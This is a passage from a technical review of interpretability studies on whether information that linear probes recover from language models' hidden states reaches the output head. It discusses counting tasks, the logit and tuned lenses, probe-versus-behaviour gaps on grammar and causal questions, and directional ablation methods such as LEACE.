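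Garcia attributes the difference between counts and predicted tokens to training, which pulls each digit's output vector towards the average state that precedes that digit. Dates, ordinals and numbered lists supply most of the digits in ordinary text, so this average may contain little about counts. That is a plausible reason for a weak pull. Garcia also argues that once a digit's vector is orthogonal to the count direction, the gradient along that direction nearly vanishes, so the vector stays there. But the gradient of the loss with respect to the output vector of token t is the average of

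(pₜ − yₜ)x

where pₜ is the predicted probability of t, yₜ is 1 if t really comes next and 0 otherwise, and x is the final state. The component of this gradient along the count direction depends on whether the count predicts the model's errors, and the current angle doesn't enter directly. If "4" follows a passage about four cats and the model gives it a low probability, that example pulls the vector for "4" towards the state, even from 90 degrees. Such examples may be too rare to matter, but orthogonality alone doesn't cancel their effect.

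The largest cosines in the table come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The model answered 70.2% of 5,000 questions correctly, and the probe's cosines with the vectors for A, B, C and D were 0.31 to 0.48 (angles of 61 to 72 degrees). Garcia takes this as a sign that the output head is already aligned with the answer. MMLU is the table's clearest example of large cosines accompanying good performance.

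However, these are cosines with single output vectors, which share a large component. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.518 between output vectors and their mean over the vocabulary. In such a model, a probe pointing along the mean could have a cosine of about 0.5 with the output vectors for all four letters and still carry no information about which letter is right. Cosines with differences between output vectors, such as "A" minus "B", would rule this out.

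The order of the two controls is also surprising. The output head completely determines the predicted-token probe's label, and that probe's cosine is 0.115. The MMLU probe's cosine is about three to four times as large, even though its label matches the model's answer only 70% of the time. If the size of the cosine measured how fully a model reads something out, the predicted-token probe should have the larger cosine.

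Garcia's other negative control used maths word problems from GSM8K. Probes couldn't recover the answers (R² was at most 0.016 on 252 problems), so there was no meaningful probe direction to compare with the output vectors.

Nearly right angles also occur in ordinary, successful prediction. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) measured the angle between the output vector of the token a model predicts and the directions in which hidden states vary most between prompts. Over all layers of ten instruction-tuned models, the angle averaged 83.8 degrees for questions with a one-token answer and 86.7 degrees for open-ended prompts. At the last layer, it fell to about 73 and 82 degrees. Guda suggests that models keep most of their variation away from the readout so that it doesn't disturb the choice of token. Guda used directions of variance, not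 probe directions, so the angles aren't directly comparable with Garcia's, but they show that a model can choose a token confidently while most of the variation in its state is almost perpendicular to that token's vector.

### Similar cosines, different accuracy

Garcia also tested Qwen3-8B on 540 counting prompts that were more natural than the synthetic ones. They covered eight kinds of things, including dogs, tools and books, in eight styles, including recipes and news reports. The average absolute cosine was nearly the same, at 0.015 on the natural prompts and 0.016 on the synthetic ones, but the model answered 88.7% of the natural prompts correctly and 13.7% of the synthetic ones.

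Much of this difference in accuracy may come from the protocol, since the model could write several tokens on the natural prompts but had to answer the synthetic ones in a single step restricted to digits. Comparing the two accuracies therefore can't show how much easier the natural prompts were.

According to Garcia, writing several tokens lets the model get around the misalignment. On 300 counting prompts in chat format, the first token was the right digit only 22% of the time, because the model began with a marker that opens its reasoning. Garcia puts its accuracy at 91% when it could continue. But to answer correctly, the model must still write the right digit at some step, using the same output head and the same nine digit vectors, so the final state at that step must favour that digit. A small cosine for a probe on the prompt doesn't rule this out, since the model can move the count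 into other directions as it writes, or copy a number from its own reasoning.

This makes it hard to treat the angle as a fixed defect in the output head. Garcia describes the bottleneck as "a property of the weight matrix, not the task distribution". If so, the bottleneck is also present on the natural prompts, where the model is usually right.

Four of Garcia's tasks share a protocol, with one step, nine allowed digits and 600 prompts each. Qwen3-8B got 13.7% right on counting items in a passage, 49.3% on counting a letter's occurrences, 57.7% on the length of a list and 93.3% on addition. Guessing would give 11.1%. Garcia calls the geometric bottleneck "intact across all tasks", mainly because rounding a probe's prediction gave 96.8 to 100% accuracy on all four. A bottleneck equally present in all four tasks can't explain why the model does so much better on addition. A fairer test would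 compare the tasks' cosines, measured at the last layer with contrasts between digits.

The comparison between chat and plain formats gives the geometric account more support. The chat format had both a higher mean cosine and higher accuracy (65.5% compared with 48.8%). Garcia calls the higher cosine a "necessary geometric signature" of the improvement, but a rise in both quantities doesn't show that either was necessary for the other. Garcia notes that the chat format also changes how attention gathers information from the prompt.

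Another of Garcia's checks doesn't fit the same pattern. Across four ways of presenting identical counting questions, mean cosines ranged from 0.014 to 0.026 and accuracy from 9% to 21%. The plain format in the other comparison had a lower cosine, 0.0101, but higher accuracy, 48.8%. The questions in the two comparisons may have differed in difficulty, which is another reason not to infer accuracy from a cosine. Retraining the attention weights greatly improved counting, while the layer-2 cosine changed only from 0.0089 to 0.0070.

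### Two probes for the same count

Garcia fitted one probe on 400 natural prompts and another on 400 synthetic ones, all in chat format, and found a cosine of 0.114 between the two. Random directions have an expected cosine of zero, and 0.114 is seven standard deviations above that. The probes are therefore more similar than chance would predict, but they are still more than 83 degrees apart. Garcia concludes that the model encodes counts in separate subspaces for different formats.

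Noise in the probes could account for part of the angle between the natural-prompt and synthetic-prompt probes. Comparing probes fitted on separate sets of prompts within each format would show how much to correct for it. For example, if such probes had a cosine of 0.25 with each other in both formats, the estimated noise-free cosine between the formats would be 0.114/0.25 = 0.46.

If the cosine of 0.114 between the synthetic and natural-language probes is accurate, a small cosine between a probe and an output vector is not enough to show that the output head is misaligned. Suppose an output head read the count along exactly the direction of the natural-language probe. Its cosine with the synthetic probe would be 0.114, so a researcher who had only the synthetic probe might call the head misaligned, although it would read natural-language counts perfectly.

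An easier way to test whether two probes detect the same thing is to apply one to the other's data. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* with five models of under 4 billion parameters, one of them in two versions. They trained probes on simulated street scenes that differed in only one feature, such as the number of pedestrians. On real photographs, the probes detected whether a pedestrian was present with 81.5 to 97.6% accuracy, depending on the model, and counted pedestrians with 61.5 to 90.4% accuracy. The counting figures are rough because that test had only 52 photographs, but they show that a probe can work well outside the setting it was trained in.

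Theodoridis and colleagues also compared probe directions with one another. For counting, they used the difference between the weight vectors for two objects and one object. Probes for the same concept, such as those for counting pedestrians and counting traffic barrels, were generally closer to each other than to probes for other concepts. The two probes for which way something was facing had cosines of at most 0.20, but these probes were inaccurate, so their directions may be mostly noise.

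The main result of Theodoridis and colleagues resembles those of the counting studies but does not rely on an angle. In some cases, a probe on the last token's final state was nearly perfect while the model's answers were close to chance. This happened, for example, when InternVL3.5 was asked which indicator light was on for a truck five metres away. They call this "cognitive failure" and use "perceptual failure" for cases where the probe fails too. The comparison shows a gap between probe and answer but does not explain how the output head produces it.

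### Eight tasks with an answer contrast

*Say What You Know* has the better design for judging readout. It fits a linear probe on Qwen3.5-9B's last-layer state, after the final normalisation, at the position where the model gives its answer. It then compares the probe direction with an answer contrast, either "Yes" minus "No" or "B" minus "A". The probe and the contrast therefore act on the same vector in the same coordinates.

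The fourth column of the table below shows each cosine divided by 1/64, the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Task | Angle | Cosine | Standard deviations above zero | AUC of the model's output | AUC of the probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
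| M-HalDetect (false image descriptions) | 86.18° | 0.067 | 4.3 | 0.846 | 0.890 | 0.044 |
| XD-Violence (violence in video) | 86.42° | 0.062 | 4.0 | 0.904 | 0.968 | 0.065 |
| HatefulMemes | 86.93° | 0.054 | 3.4 | 0.769 | 0.832 | 0.063 |
| UBnormal (anomalies in synthetic video) | 87.15° | 0.050 | 3.2 | 0.729 | 0.796 | 0.067 |
| MMSD2.0 (sarcasm) | 87.38° | 0.046 | 2.9 | 0.840 | 0.913 | 0.072 |
| CrisisMMD (useful disaster posts) | 87.86° | 0.037 | 2.4 | 0.891 | 0.982 | 0.091 |
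| PathVQA (pathology images) | 88.41° | 0.028 | 1.8 | 0.852 | 0.972 | 0.120 |
| UCF-Crime (surveillance video) | 88.74° | 0.022 | 1.4 | 0.771 | 0.899 | 0.127 |

On most tasks the alignment is weak but exceeds the isotropic baseline. The model's logit difference is the state's component along the answer contrast, scaled by the contrast's length, so the column for the model's output also shows how well that contrast works as a classifier. The contrast is 86 to 89 degrees from the probe but still separates the classes with an AUC of 0.729 to 0.904, so the angle is not evidence that the probe's information goes "largely unused".

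On HatefulMemes, the model and the probe tend to be wrong on the same memes, despite an angle of almost 87 degrees between the two directions. The model answered 65.8% of the memes correctly and the probe 74.3%, and they disagreed on 23.7%. Both were therefore wrong on about 18%, twice the 9% expected if their errors were independent. This doesn't show that the output head uses the component along w, because some memes may simply be hard to judge from any direction in the state.

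A bias towards one answer also causes errors, and the angle doesn't measure this bias. On CrisisMMD, the model ranked the posts well, with an AUC of 0.891, but only 85.2% of its answers were correct, compared with 93.2% for the probe. *Say What You Know* attributes the errors mainly to the threshold between the two answers. Moving that threshold could correct many of them without changing either direction.

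Across the eight tasks, the cosine has a correlation of only 0.17 with the AUC of the model's output. For example, the model did better on UCF-Crime than on UBnormal, though the cosine for UCF-Crime was less than half as large. But the correlation between the cosine and the gap in AUC between probe and output is −0.97. The gap widens as the cosine shrinks, with only one neighbouring pair of tasks out of order. Only eight of the 40,320 possible orders of eight tasks come at least that close to a perfect match. The paper reports neither correlation, but both can be calculated from its figures.

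The second correlation is the best evidence here that the angle has some connection with readout. If the probe and the answer contrast pointed in the same direction, their AUCs would be identical, so we would expect some relation near a cosine of 1. A clear relation at cosines between 0.02 and 0.07 is more surprising. Noise in the probes probably doesn't explain it, because noise would lower both the cosine and the probe's AUC, making the gap between the AUCs smaller at low cosines.

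The result may not hold for other tasks. Four of the eight tasks use the same pair of words and the other four use the same pair of letters. The three video probes were also trained differently from the rest, with labels for whole videos instead of single frames. If the result does hold, the cosine would help predict how much a probe can improve on the output when the model, layer and procedure stay the same. It wouldn't indicate whether the output was good or bad, and a comparison with Garcia's early-layer probes and single digit vectors wouldn't hold those three factors constant.

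Other internal measurements can follow a model's performance closely. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) compares variants of a vision-language model that feeds intermediate vectors back into itself before answering. A probe on the state that produces the answer was 50.2% to 69.1% accurate, depending on the variant, and its accuracy correlated at 0.98 with the variants' scores on a visual benchmark. For a probe on the intermediate vectors, the correlation was only 0.20. The cosine in the title is between the intermediate vectors and their training targets, and it didn't show where the answer could be found. But probe accuracy is less helpful for counting, because count probes are nearly perfect whether the model answers well or badly.

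### Count subspaces and the whole vocabulary

Sunnam and colleagues make a stronger geometric claim than Garcia, because theirs covers the whole subspace that carries the count. They combined linear probes with a signal-to-noise ratio to track the count through their six models, and found it remained decodable up to the final layer.

What orthogonality to the digits' output vectors shows depends on how the subspace is defined. If it contains every direction in which the average final state moves as the count changes, exact orthogonality would mean that the average digit logits don't change with the count. This would be much more informative than a zero cosine with one probe direction. If the subspace contains only the weights of several probes, the digit logits could still vary with the count through correlations in the states.

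Sunnam and colleagues describe the count as "geometrically inaccessible to the output projection". That can be true of the digits' logits, but not of the whole output head if its vectors span the hidden state's full space. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 151,936 output vectors for a space of 4,096 dimensions. If they span it, every probe direction w is a weighted sum of output vectors, and the probe's score is the same weighted sum of the model's logits. A researcher could then recover the count from the full set of logits exactly as accurately as with a probe on the final normalised state, even if the nine digits' logits didn't reflect it.

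In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) define a feature as communicable through the output head if some weighted sum of the logits recovers it in every context. They argue that such a feature must occupy the same subspace in every context, and that the word for a concept should supply the concept's direction. For example, the state produced by "France" should help identify "the country of the Eiffel Tower".

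To test this, they ran each class name through a model and recorded the outputs of its attention heads. They subtracted the average over all the classes, to remove what the names had in common, and used the remaining vectors to classify sentences that didn't mention the class. This required no labelled sentences. In Llama 3 8B, the best head identified the right animal group 84.2% of the time and the right country 83.0%, compared with about 17% and 20% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for emotions (52.4%) and cartoon characters (54.5%).

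These figures are for the best single head on each task, so choosing among many heads may have inflated them. Saurez and colleagues also found that in 86.0 to 97.6% of heads, depending on the task, the vector for a class name was more similar to sentences about its own class than to sentences about other classes. A word's internal vector can therefore align with text that expresses the same concept. However, these vectors come from attention heads, not the output head, so they don't show that a count or a country aligns with the output vector for its name.

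They also found that in Mistral-7B, the class-name vectors identified the country with 81.4% accuracy, while the model's own probabilities for the country names favoured the right one only 33.9% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which adds up the log-probabilities of a name's tokens and so tends to penalise names with more tokens. For animals, the model's own probabilities did better, with 92.3% accuracy compared with 75.7% for the class-name vectors.

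## Reading the same hidden states through the model's own output head

A researcher who has stored hidden states for a probe can also pass them through the model's own output head, which tests readout more directly than an angle does. For two candidate answers a and b, each prompt gets the score

s = (u_a − u_b)·x

where x is the final normalised state at the last position of the prompt. The score is the gap between the two logits. The researcher computes it for prompts whose true answer is a and for prompts whose true answer is b, and then checks how well it separates them. This requires no training, and because the calculation uses real states, it takes their covariance into account.

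The AUC is a good measure of separation. Suppose the gap (the score for "8" minus the score for "3") averages −4 on passages with three items and −1 on passages with eight, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The model then scores "3" above "8" on 84% of the eight-item passages, but the AUC is 0.98 because the gap is nearly always higher when there are eight items. The errors come from a bias towards "3". If the gap averaged −2.5 in both groups, the model would also get most eight-item passages wrong, but the AUC would be 0.5 because the gap would carry no information about the count. *Say What You Know* measured its answer contrasts with the AUC.

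Nine digits give 36 pairwise contrasts. Another option is to train a small classifier on the nine digit logits alone and see whether it recovers the count. Its accuracy needs a baseline from nine random directions, since even a random direction carries some information about the count if the count moves the state far enough.

The accuracy of the model's top answer can't separate bias from missing information. When asked to find the largest number in a passage, Qwen3-8B always answered "1", and Garcia concluded that the output head had no access to the largest number. But a strong bias towards "1" would produce the same answers even if the other digits' logits closely tracked the right answer. The same problem affects another comparison, in which a logistic classifier on the final layer's states identified the count with 100% accuracy, while the model's own digit logits were right about 10%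 of the time, no better than guessing. As with *RepProbe*, this proves only that a different output head could have read the count.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output head to the hidden state from an earlier layer, usually at the last position of the prompt. At the last layer and last position, this calculation produces the model's ordinary output, so the lens gives information beyond the model's own answers only at earlier layers.

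The main difficulty is that the output head was never trained on intermediate hidden states. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, used it only on the last ten layers for this reason. Even when the reading is clear, *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information those layers depend on may never appear as a top token.

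The tuned lens is meant to correct the mismatch by transforming each layer's hidden state h before applying the output head. It replaces h with Ah + b, where A is a d × d matrix and b is a vector, both specific to that layer, and then applies the final normalisation and output head as usual. To fit A and b, a researcher runs the model on ordinary text and adjusts them to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. The model's own weights stay fixed.

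Converting the hidden states before applying the output head improves decoding substantially. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the raw lens decoded middle layers with 5 to 8% accuracy and a learned linear lens with 30 to 36%. Kaplan compared several conversions halfway through a 0.5-billion-parameter model, counting a token as acceptable if it was among the full model's likely choices. The raw output head produced acceptable tokens at most 1.4% of the time. The best rotation of the state raised this to only 5 to 10%, while a rotation with a scale factor raised it to 35 to 47% and an unrestricted matrix to 61 to 78%.

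A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, while a count probe is trained to predict the true count. If the model is going to answer "3" to a passage about four cats, a perfect tuned lens also gives "3". The lens therefore can't be expected to recover a correct answer that the model fails to give.

A fitted lens can also give a misleading picture of early layers. It may learn to predict the final answer from clues in the state before the model has computed that answer, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. When the clues are weak, it predicts common words. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the ten most frequent tokens dominated the tuned lens's early-layer predictions. A lens also does not necessarily transfer to new kinds of text. One that Kaplan fitted on prose gave acceptable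 tokens 66% of the time on prose but only 17% on computer code. A lens fitted on ordinary text might fail on synthetic counting prompts for reasons unrelated to counting.

### How much of the count reaches the digit logits

Garcia applied the logit lens to 500 counting prompts at every layer of Qwen3-8B and scored a prompt as correct if the true count had the highest logit among the numbers 1 to 20.

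| State | Best lens accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the counted items' positions | 23.4% | 21 |
| Last position of the prompt | 41.6% | 26 |
| Last position, final layer | 38.6% | 35 |

The layers are numbered 0 to 35. The true counts were 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12 in equal numbers, so a model that always gave the same answer from this set would score about 17%. Qwen3-8B has no single output vector for 12, which is a problem for scoring examples with that count.

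The result at averaged positions is hard to interpret because the output head never receives an averaged state. The model uses each separate state at "cat" to predict the next word, not to report the count. Averaging can also create information about the total. If the state at each cat recorded only its place in the sequence, from 1 to n, the average would be (n + 1)/2, and a linear probe could recover n although no single position held the total. The evidence for a stored count therefore comes from the last position, where a layer-2 probe also recovered the count.

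The lens results at the last position are evidence that a chance-level cosine is compatible with substantial readout. Lens accuracy began to rise at layer 22, and for counts of 1 to 3 it reached about 73% by layer 30. Always giving the same answer would be correct on only a third of those prompts, so the digit logits must have distinguished between small counts. Every count appeared with every passage length, which rules out length as a simple explanation. Yet the count probe's cosines with the output vectors at that position were at most 0.014, about the average for random directions.

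Readout was much worse for larger counts. If half the 500 prompts had counts of 1 to 3, 73% accuracy on those prompts contributes 36.5 percentage points to overall accuracy. Overall accuracy never exceeded 41.6%, so at layer 30 the lens could have been right on at most about 10% of prompts with counts of 5, 8 or 12. Garcia describes a lossy process in which upper layers move only part of the count into directions that the output head reads. This description fits the lens results better than the claim that the count is geometrically inaccessible. On prompts the model got right, the correct number had the highest logit at an average of 15.5 of the 36 layers, compared with 2.4 on prompts it got wrong.

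The figures also vary widely with the prompts, even with the same output vectors. The 38.6% at the final layer is the model's own accuracy when it must choose a number from 1 to 20, compared with 13.7% on the prompts of Garcia's main comparison. The final-layer lens scored 9.3% and 10.8% on two other sets of counting prompts, and 95.0% on addition.

It is less clear how close the right digit comes to being the model's top prediction. In one analysis of the unmodified model, Garcia found that "1" ranked 9th in the whole vocabulary when the count was 1, and "9" ranked 93rd when the count was 9. In another, the right digit's median rank was about 56,000. Even the higher rankings don't establish that the count was read out, because "1" may rank above "9" whatever the count is. A more useful test would compare the rank of "9" on passages with nine items to its rank on passages with one.

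Garcia also tried a method similar to the tuned lens, fitting an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) from each layer's states to the final layer's states. Garcia then decoded the mapped states with the model's own digit vectors. On a test with four possible counts, this gave 25.0% accuracy at every layer, which is exactly chance. Probes reached 100% on the same test, and the raw logit lens reached 45.8% at layer 28. Garcia concluded that converting states to the output head's coordinates doesn't recover the count.

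The map's failure is weak evidence for that conclusion. Leaving the state unchanged is an affine map, and it scored 45.8% at layer 28, so at least one affine map did better than the fitted one. The matrix has 16.8 million entries, so a map fitted on too few prompts could easily lose the information about the count and give the same digit for every prompt. That would score exactly 25.0% if the four counts were equally common. Even a perfect map would reproduce the model's own mistakes, because it would reproduce the final states.

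### A wrong number from a late layer

Counting can also fail because some part of the model promotes a wrong number. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five instruction-tuned models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Each model gave the same answer every time.

| Model | Answer | Probe R² | Layer where the wrong answer settles |
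|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 0.997 at layer 14 | 14 of 16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 0.95 at layer 26 | 26 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 0.977 at layer 24 | 24 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 0.86 at the final layer | None |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 0.84 at the final layer | None |

Probes recovered the count in all five models. In the two that answered correctly, R² peaked at 0.995 and 0.985 in earlier layers, then fell. Llama-3.2-3B answered wrongly, but its final-layer R² was still 0.93, higher than in either of those two. High probe accuracy therefore didn't distinguish models that answered correctly from those that didn't.

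These probes may have detected the length of the prompt rather than the count. Venkatesh fitted each one on only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repetitions, and in every prompt the count was also the length of the list. The models may rely on length too, since Qwen2.5-3B still answered 10 when a banana replaced one of the ten apples.

To find where the wrong answers came from, Venkatesh applied the logit lens before and after the attention and feed-forward steps of each layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the highest-scoring number was 12 before and after the attention step of layer 14, then 8 after the feed-forward step. The right answer, 10, stayed among the top five tokens from layer 14 to the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, the number 14 became the highest-scoring at layer 22, 10 replaced it at layers 24 and 25, and the feed-forward step of layer 26 made 14 the highest again. In all three failing models, the wrong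 answer settled between 85 and 93% of the way through the network.

Venkatesh's description of a late block overwriting a correctly encoded count fits Llama-3.2-3B better than Llama-3.2-1B. In the smaller model, the top number entering layer 14 was 12 for every length tested from 8 to 15, so the number the output head could read was already wrong before the block acted. The presence of 10 in the top five is only suggestive, since 10 may be a common guess. It would be stronger evidence if 11 replaced it for an eleven-word list.

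Removing the block had different effects in the two Llama models. When Venkatesh set the output of layer 14's feed-forward step to zero in Llama-3.2-1B, the model still answered 8 for ten apples, and its answer for lists of 12 and 15 changed from 8 to 16. The change did not correct a wrong answer at any length tested. In Llama-3.2-3B, Venkatesh replaced the output of layer 26's feed-forward step with its average over prompts that list different words. For lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14.

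All of those answers are within one of the true count, though the last may just be the old fixed answer. The replacement was the same for every length, so the variation in the answers must have come from elsewhere in the model. Information about the count, or at least the list's length, therefore reached Llama-3.2-3B's number logits, but the output of layer 26 had hidden it by pushing the answer toward 14.

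This is competition between logits, which differs from a missing readout. Each layer adds its result to the state, so the gap between two logits is the sum of the layers' contributions, apart from the rescaling in the final normalisation. Suppose that, for a list of ten items, the earlier layers put "10" ahead of "14" by 1, and a late block then shifts the gap by 1.75 in favour of "14". The model answers 14, and removing the block's contribution restores the right answer. With a missing readout, the other layers' contributions wouldn't vary with the count, so removing the block would only produce another answer unrelated to the count.

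The lens can show that the logits carry information, but not which component put it there. Comparing the state before and after a step shows that the step changed the leading answer, but the reason that answer wins may lie earlier. In layer 26 of Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the feed-forward step favoured 14 over 10 by 1.75 with the original wording, and the model answered 14. With a "how many" wording, the step still favoured 14, by 1.06, but the model answered 10. Venkatesh therefore places the trigger before layer 26. When commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, the step favoured 10 by 2.1 to 4.1, and the model answered correctly.

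The layer where an answer seems to appear also depends on the lens. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, replacing the raw lens with a learned one made the relevant computation visible six layers earlier.

Venkatesh and Garcia may both be right about their own cases, since they studied different models. Garcia's main prompts were passages that mix the counted items with others, and the answers were single digits. Venkatesh used bare lists of one repeated word, where the main answer was 10, and ran the internal analysis on single prompts. In Garcia's lens results, accuracy fell only from 41.6% at layer 26 to 38.6% at the end, so there is little sign of a late overwrite on the scale that Venkatesh found. That small net change could still be the sum of larger gains and losses on different prompts.

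### Grammar and yes-or-no questions

Two studies compare a probe, the output head and the model's answers on tasks other than counting. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, used 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German to test whether a model can identify who performs an action. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. A model that picks the nearest name gets only the first sentence right.

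Lu and colleagues measured three things for each sentence, always as a choice between the two names. *Behaviour* is the model's choice when a prompt asks the question, averaged over two prompt formats. The *head score* is computed by applying the output head to the sentence's hidden states, without any question, and comparing the logits of the two names' first tokens. The *probe* is a logistic classifier trained on the hidden states. For the head score and the probe, they report results from the best layer.

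| Model | Behaviour | Head score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 0.594 | 0.708 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3-0.6B instruct | 0.510 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-14B instruct | 0.792 | 0.792 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 0.573 | 0.688 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 0.510 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| Gemma-4 E4B base | 0.562 | 0.604 | 0.604 |
| Gemma-4 E4B instruct | 0.469 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

In every model, the head score was at least as high as the behavioural score and no higher than the probe score. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models encode who acts and can partly project this information through the output head, but fail to use it when they answer.

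The order of the columns partly reflects how the study chose the numbers. With 48 sentences, guessing has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so the best of many layers could reach about 60% by luck, which may fully explain the lowest head scores. The probe had an even wider choice because it could combine the states at both names and the verb, whereas the head score used one state. The head score also left out the final normalisation and its learned gain. Lu and colleagues caution that a low score at an intermediate layer may mean only that the layer's coordinates don't match the output head's.

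The gap at 14 billion parameters mostly disappears when the prompts are better balanced. Models often favour an option because of its place in a list, so Lu and colleagues also averaged the results over both orders. Qwen3-14B's behavioural score then rose from 0.792 to 0.917 in one version and 0.938 in another. Both figures are well above the head score of 0.792, and the model gets only three or four fewer sentences right than the probe. A question in the prompt probably helps the model compute who acts, and the head score can't capture this because it is measured on a bare sentence.

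Qwen3-14B is also the model in which the probe's success is most convincing. All eight German sentences of the "promised" kind use the same verb, so a probe could learn which verbs go with which answer. When Lu and colleagues tested probes on verbs absent from the probes' training data, accuracy on sentences of this kind stayed as high as 94% in Qwen3-14B but fell sharply in the six smaller models. In those models, memorised verbs may explain part of the gap between probe and behaviour.

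Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a larger gap on questions about cause and effect. They used 80 items from the CLadder benchmark in which the prompt contradicts common sense, such as by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Their probes, trained on items that agree with common sense, scored 0.969 to 1.000 on these items in nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 52.5% of the time, and the logit lens reached only 50 to 58.3% even at its best layer.

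The lens result has the same weakness as the digit accuracies, so it does not establish that the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits carries almost no information. Ding and Zhang scored balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on items whose answer is yes and items whose answer is no. Two of the models answered "Yes" to all 80 items, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50% however well the size of the logit gap tracks the right answer. The AUC of that gap would show whether it separates the yes items from the no items.

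A bias in how the models answer is consistent with some of the other results. On a version of the items where "Yes" was always right, Qwen2.5-7B gave "Yes" an average probability of 20%, and on 41% of the items it put more than 97% of the probability on a single answer, usually "No". When the question offered the two causal directions as options A and B, the model was right almost every time. Accuracy stayed below 40% when A meant "Yes" and B meant "No", so the improvement didn't come from using letters. But changing the question also changes the hidden states, so the model's success with the two directions doesn't show what the hidden states for the yes-or-no question contained.

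The probe's task may have differed from the model's. Ding and Zhang paired each item with a reversed one, so that "does smoking cause cancer?" also appeared as "does cancer cause smoking?", and they acknowledge that the probe's labels were partly confounded with the form of the question. The probe's accuracies are multiples of 1/160, which suggests that they cover both versions, while the models' answers were scored on 80 items. A probe could do very well just by recognising the reversed form. Ding and Zhang therefore built six further sets of 24 items to separate direct causation from correlation, shared causes and misleading causal words. On these, both the probe for Qwen2.5-14B and the model's own yes-or-no answers were right every time.

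## Removing or adding directions in the hidden state

Directional ablation tests which parts of the hidden state a model's answer depends on. The researcher deletes one component of the state partway through a run, runs the remaining layers on the altered state, and checks whether the answer changes. This is more selective than Venkatesh's removal of a late feed-forward step, which deleted everything the step contributed.

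If ŵ is a direction scaled to length 1, the state's component along it is ŵ·h, and the ablation subtracts that component:

h′ = h − (ŵ·h)ŵ

After a researcher subtracts the hidden state's component along ŵ, a probe with weights along ŵ gives the same prediction on every prompt. To remove a whole subspace, the researcher subtracts the components along several perpendicular directions that span it.

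Setting a component to zero can be a large change even when the component carries little information. If the component always lies between 48 and 52, with an average of 50, zeroing it moves every state by about 50 units, far outside the normal range. Mean ablation instead sets the component to its average, which removes the same variation but moves no state by more than 2 units.

Removing any direction may lower accuracy, so the drop should be compared with a baseline. Suppose removing a count direction lowers accuracy from 60% to 55%. If removing random directions lowers it just as much, the drop doesn't show that the count direction matters more than others. But a random direction can be too weak a control. In 4,096 dimensions, it holds on average 1/4096 of the state's squared length, so removing it barely changes the state. A direction estimated from hidden states may hold far more, and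 a fair control should remove a similar amount.

### What remains after removing a probe direction

Removing the probe direction w usually doesn't remove the count. In the earlier example of a probe that cancels noise, the state is (c − n, n), where c is the count and n is independent noise. The best probe is w = (1, 1) and the encoding direction is (1, 0). The table shows the logit of a token whose output vector is (1, −1), with c and n measured from their averages.

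| Removed | Remaining state | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (c − n, n) | c − 2n |
| Probe direction | (c/2 − n, n − c/2) | c − 2n |
| Encoding direction | (0, n) | −n |
| Count, by LEACE | (−n, n) | −2n |

Removing the probe direction doesn't change this logit, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the logit doesn't depend on the count.

Removing the encoding direction works because it brings every coordinate's covariance with the count to zero, so no linear regression can do better than guessing the average. It also deletes whatever else varies along that direction. LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes all linear information about a label with the smallest average change to the states. For a single numerical label and average state μ, it amounts to

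h′ = h − a · (w·(h − μ)) / (w·a)

where a is the encoding direction. LEACE estimates the count with the probe and subtracts the matching amount of the encoding direction, so the noise in the example survives.

In the earlier *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues trained a linear classifier for a property such as part of speech, projected its weights out of the hidden state, and repeated this on what remained. They then measured how well the language model still predicted words. As a control, they did the same with classifiers for arbitrary word labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. Word prediction also got worse in the control, because those directions identify individual words, but it declined more slowly.

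Repeated projection can remove many directions that are barely related to the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared it with LEACE and with mean projection, which removes the differences between the classes' average states. Both alternatives removed the property more completely and distorted the rest of the space less.

### Calendar dates and Distributed Alignment Search

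Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) give the most detailed comparison of a probe with directions that a model depends on. In *When and How Long?*, they asked models questions such as how many days lie between 15 March and 22 June. Their ridge probe predicts the sine and cosine of a date's position in the year, so that 31 December and 1 January are next to each other. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and 2,304 dimensions, the probe reached an R² of 0.981 at layer 1 and up to 0.996 elsewhere.

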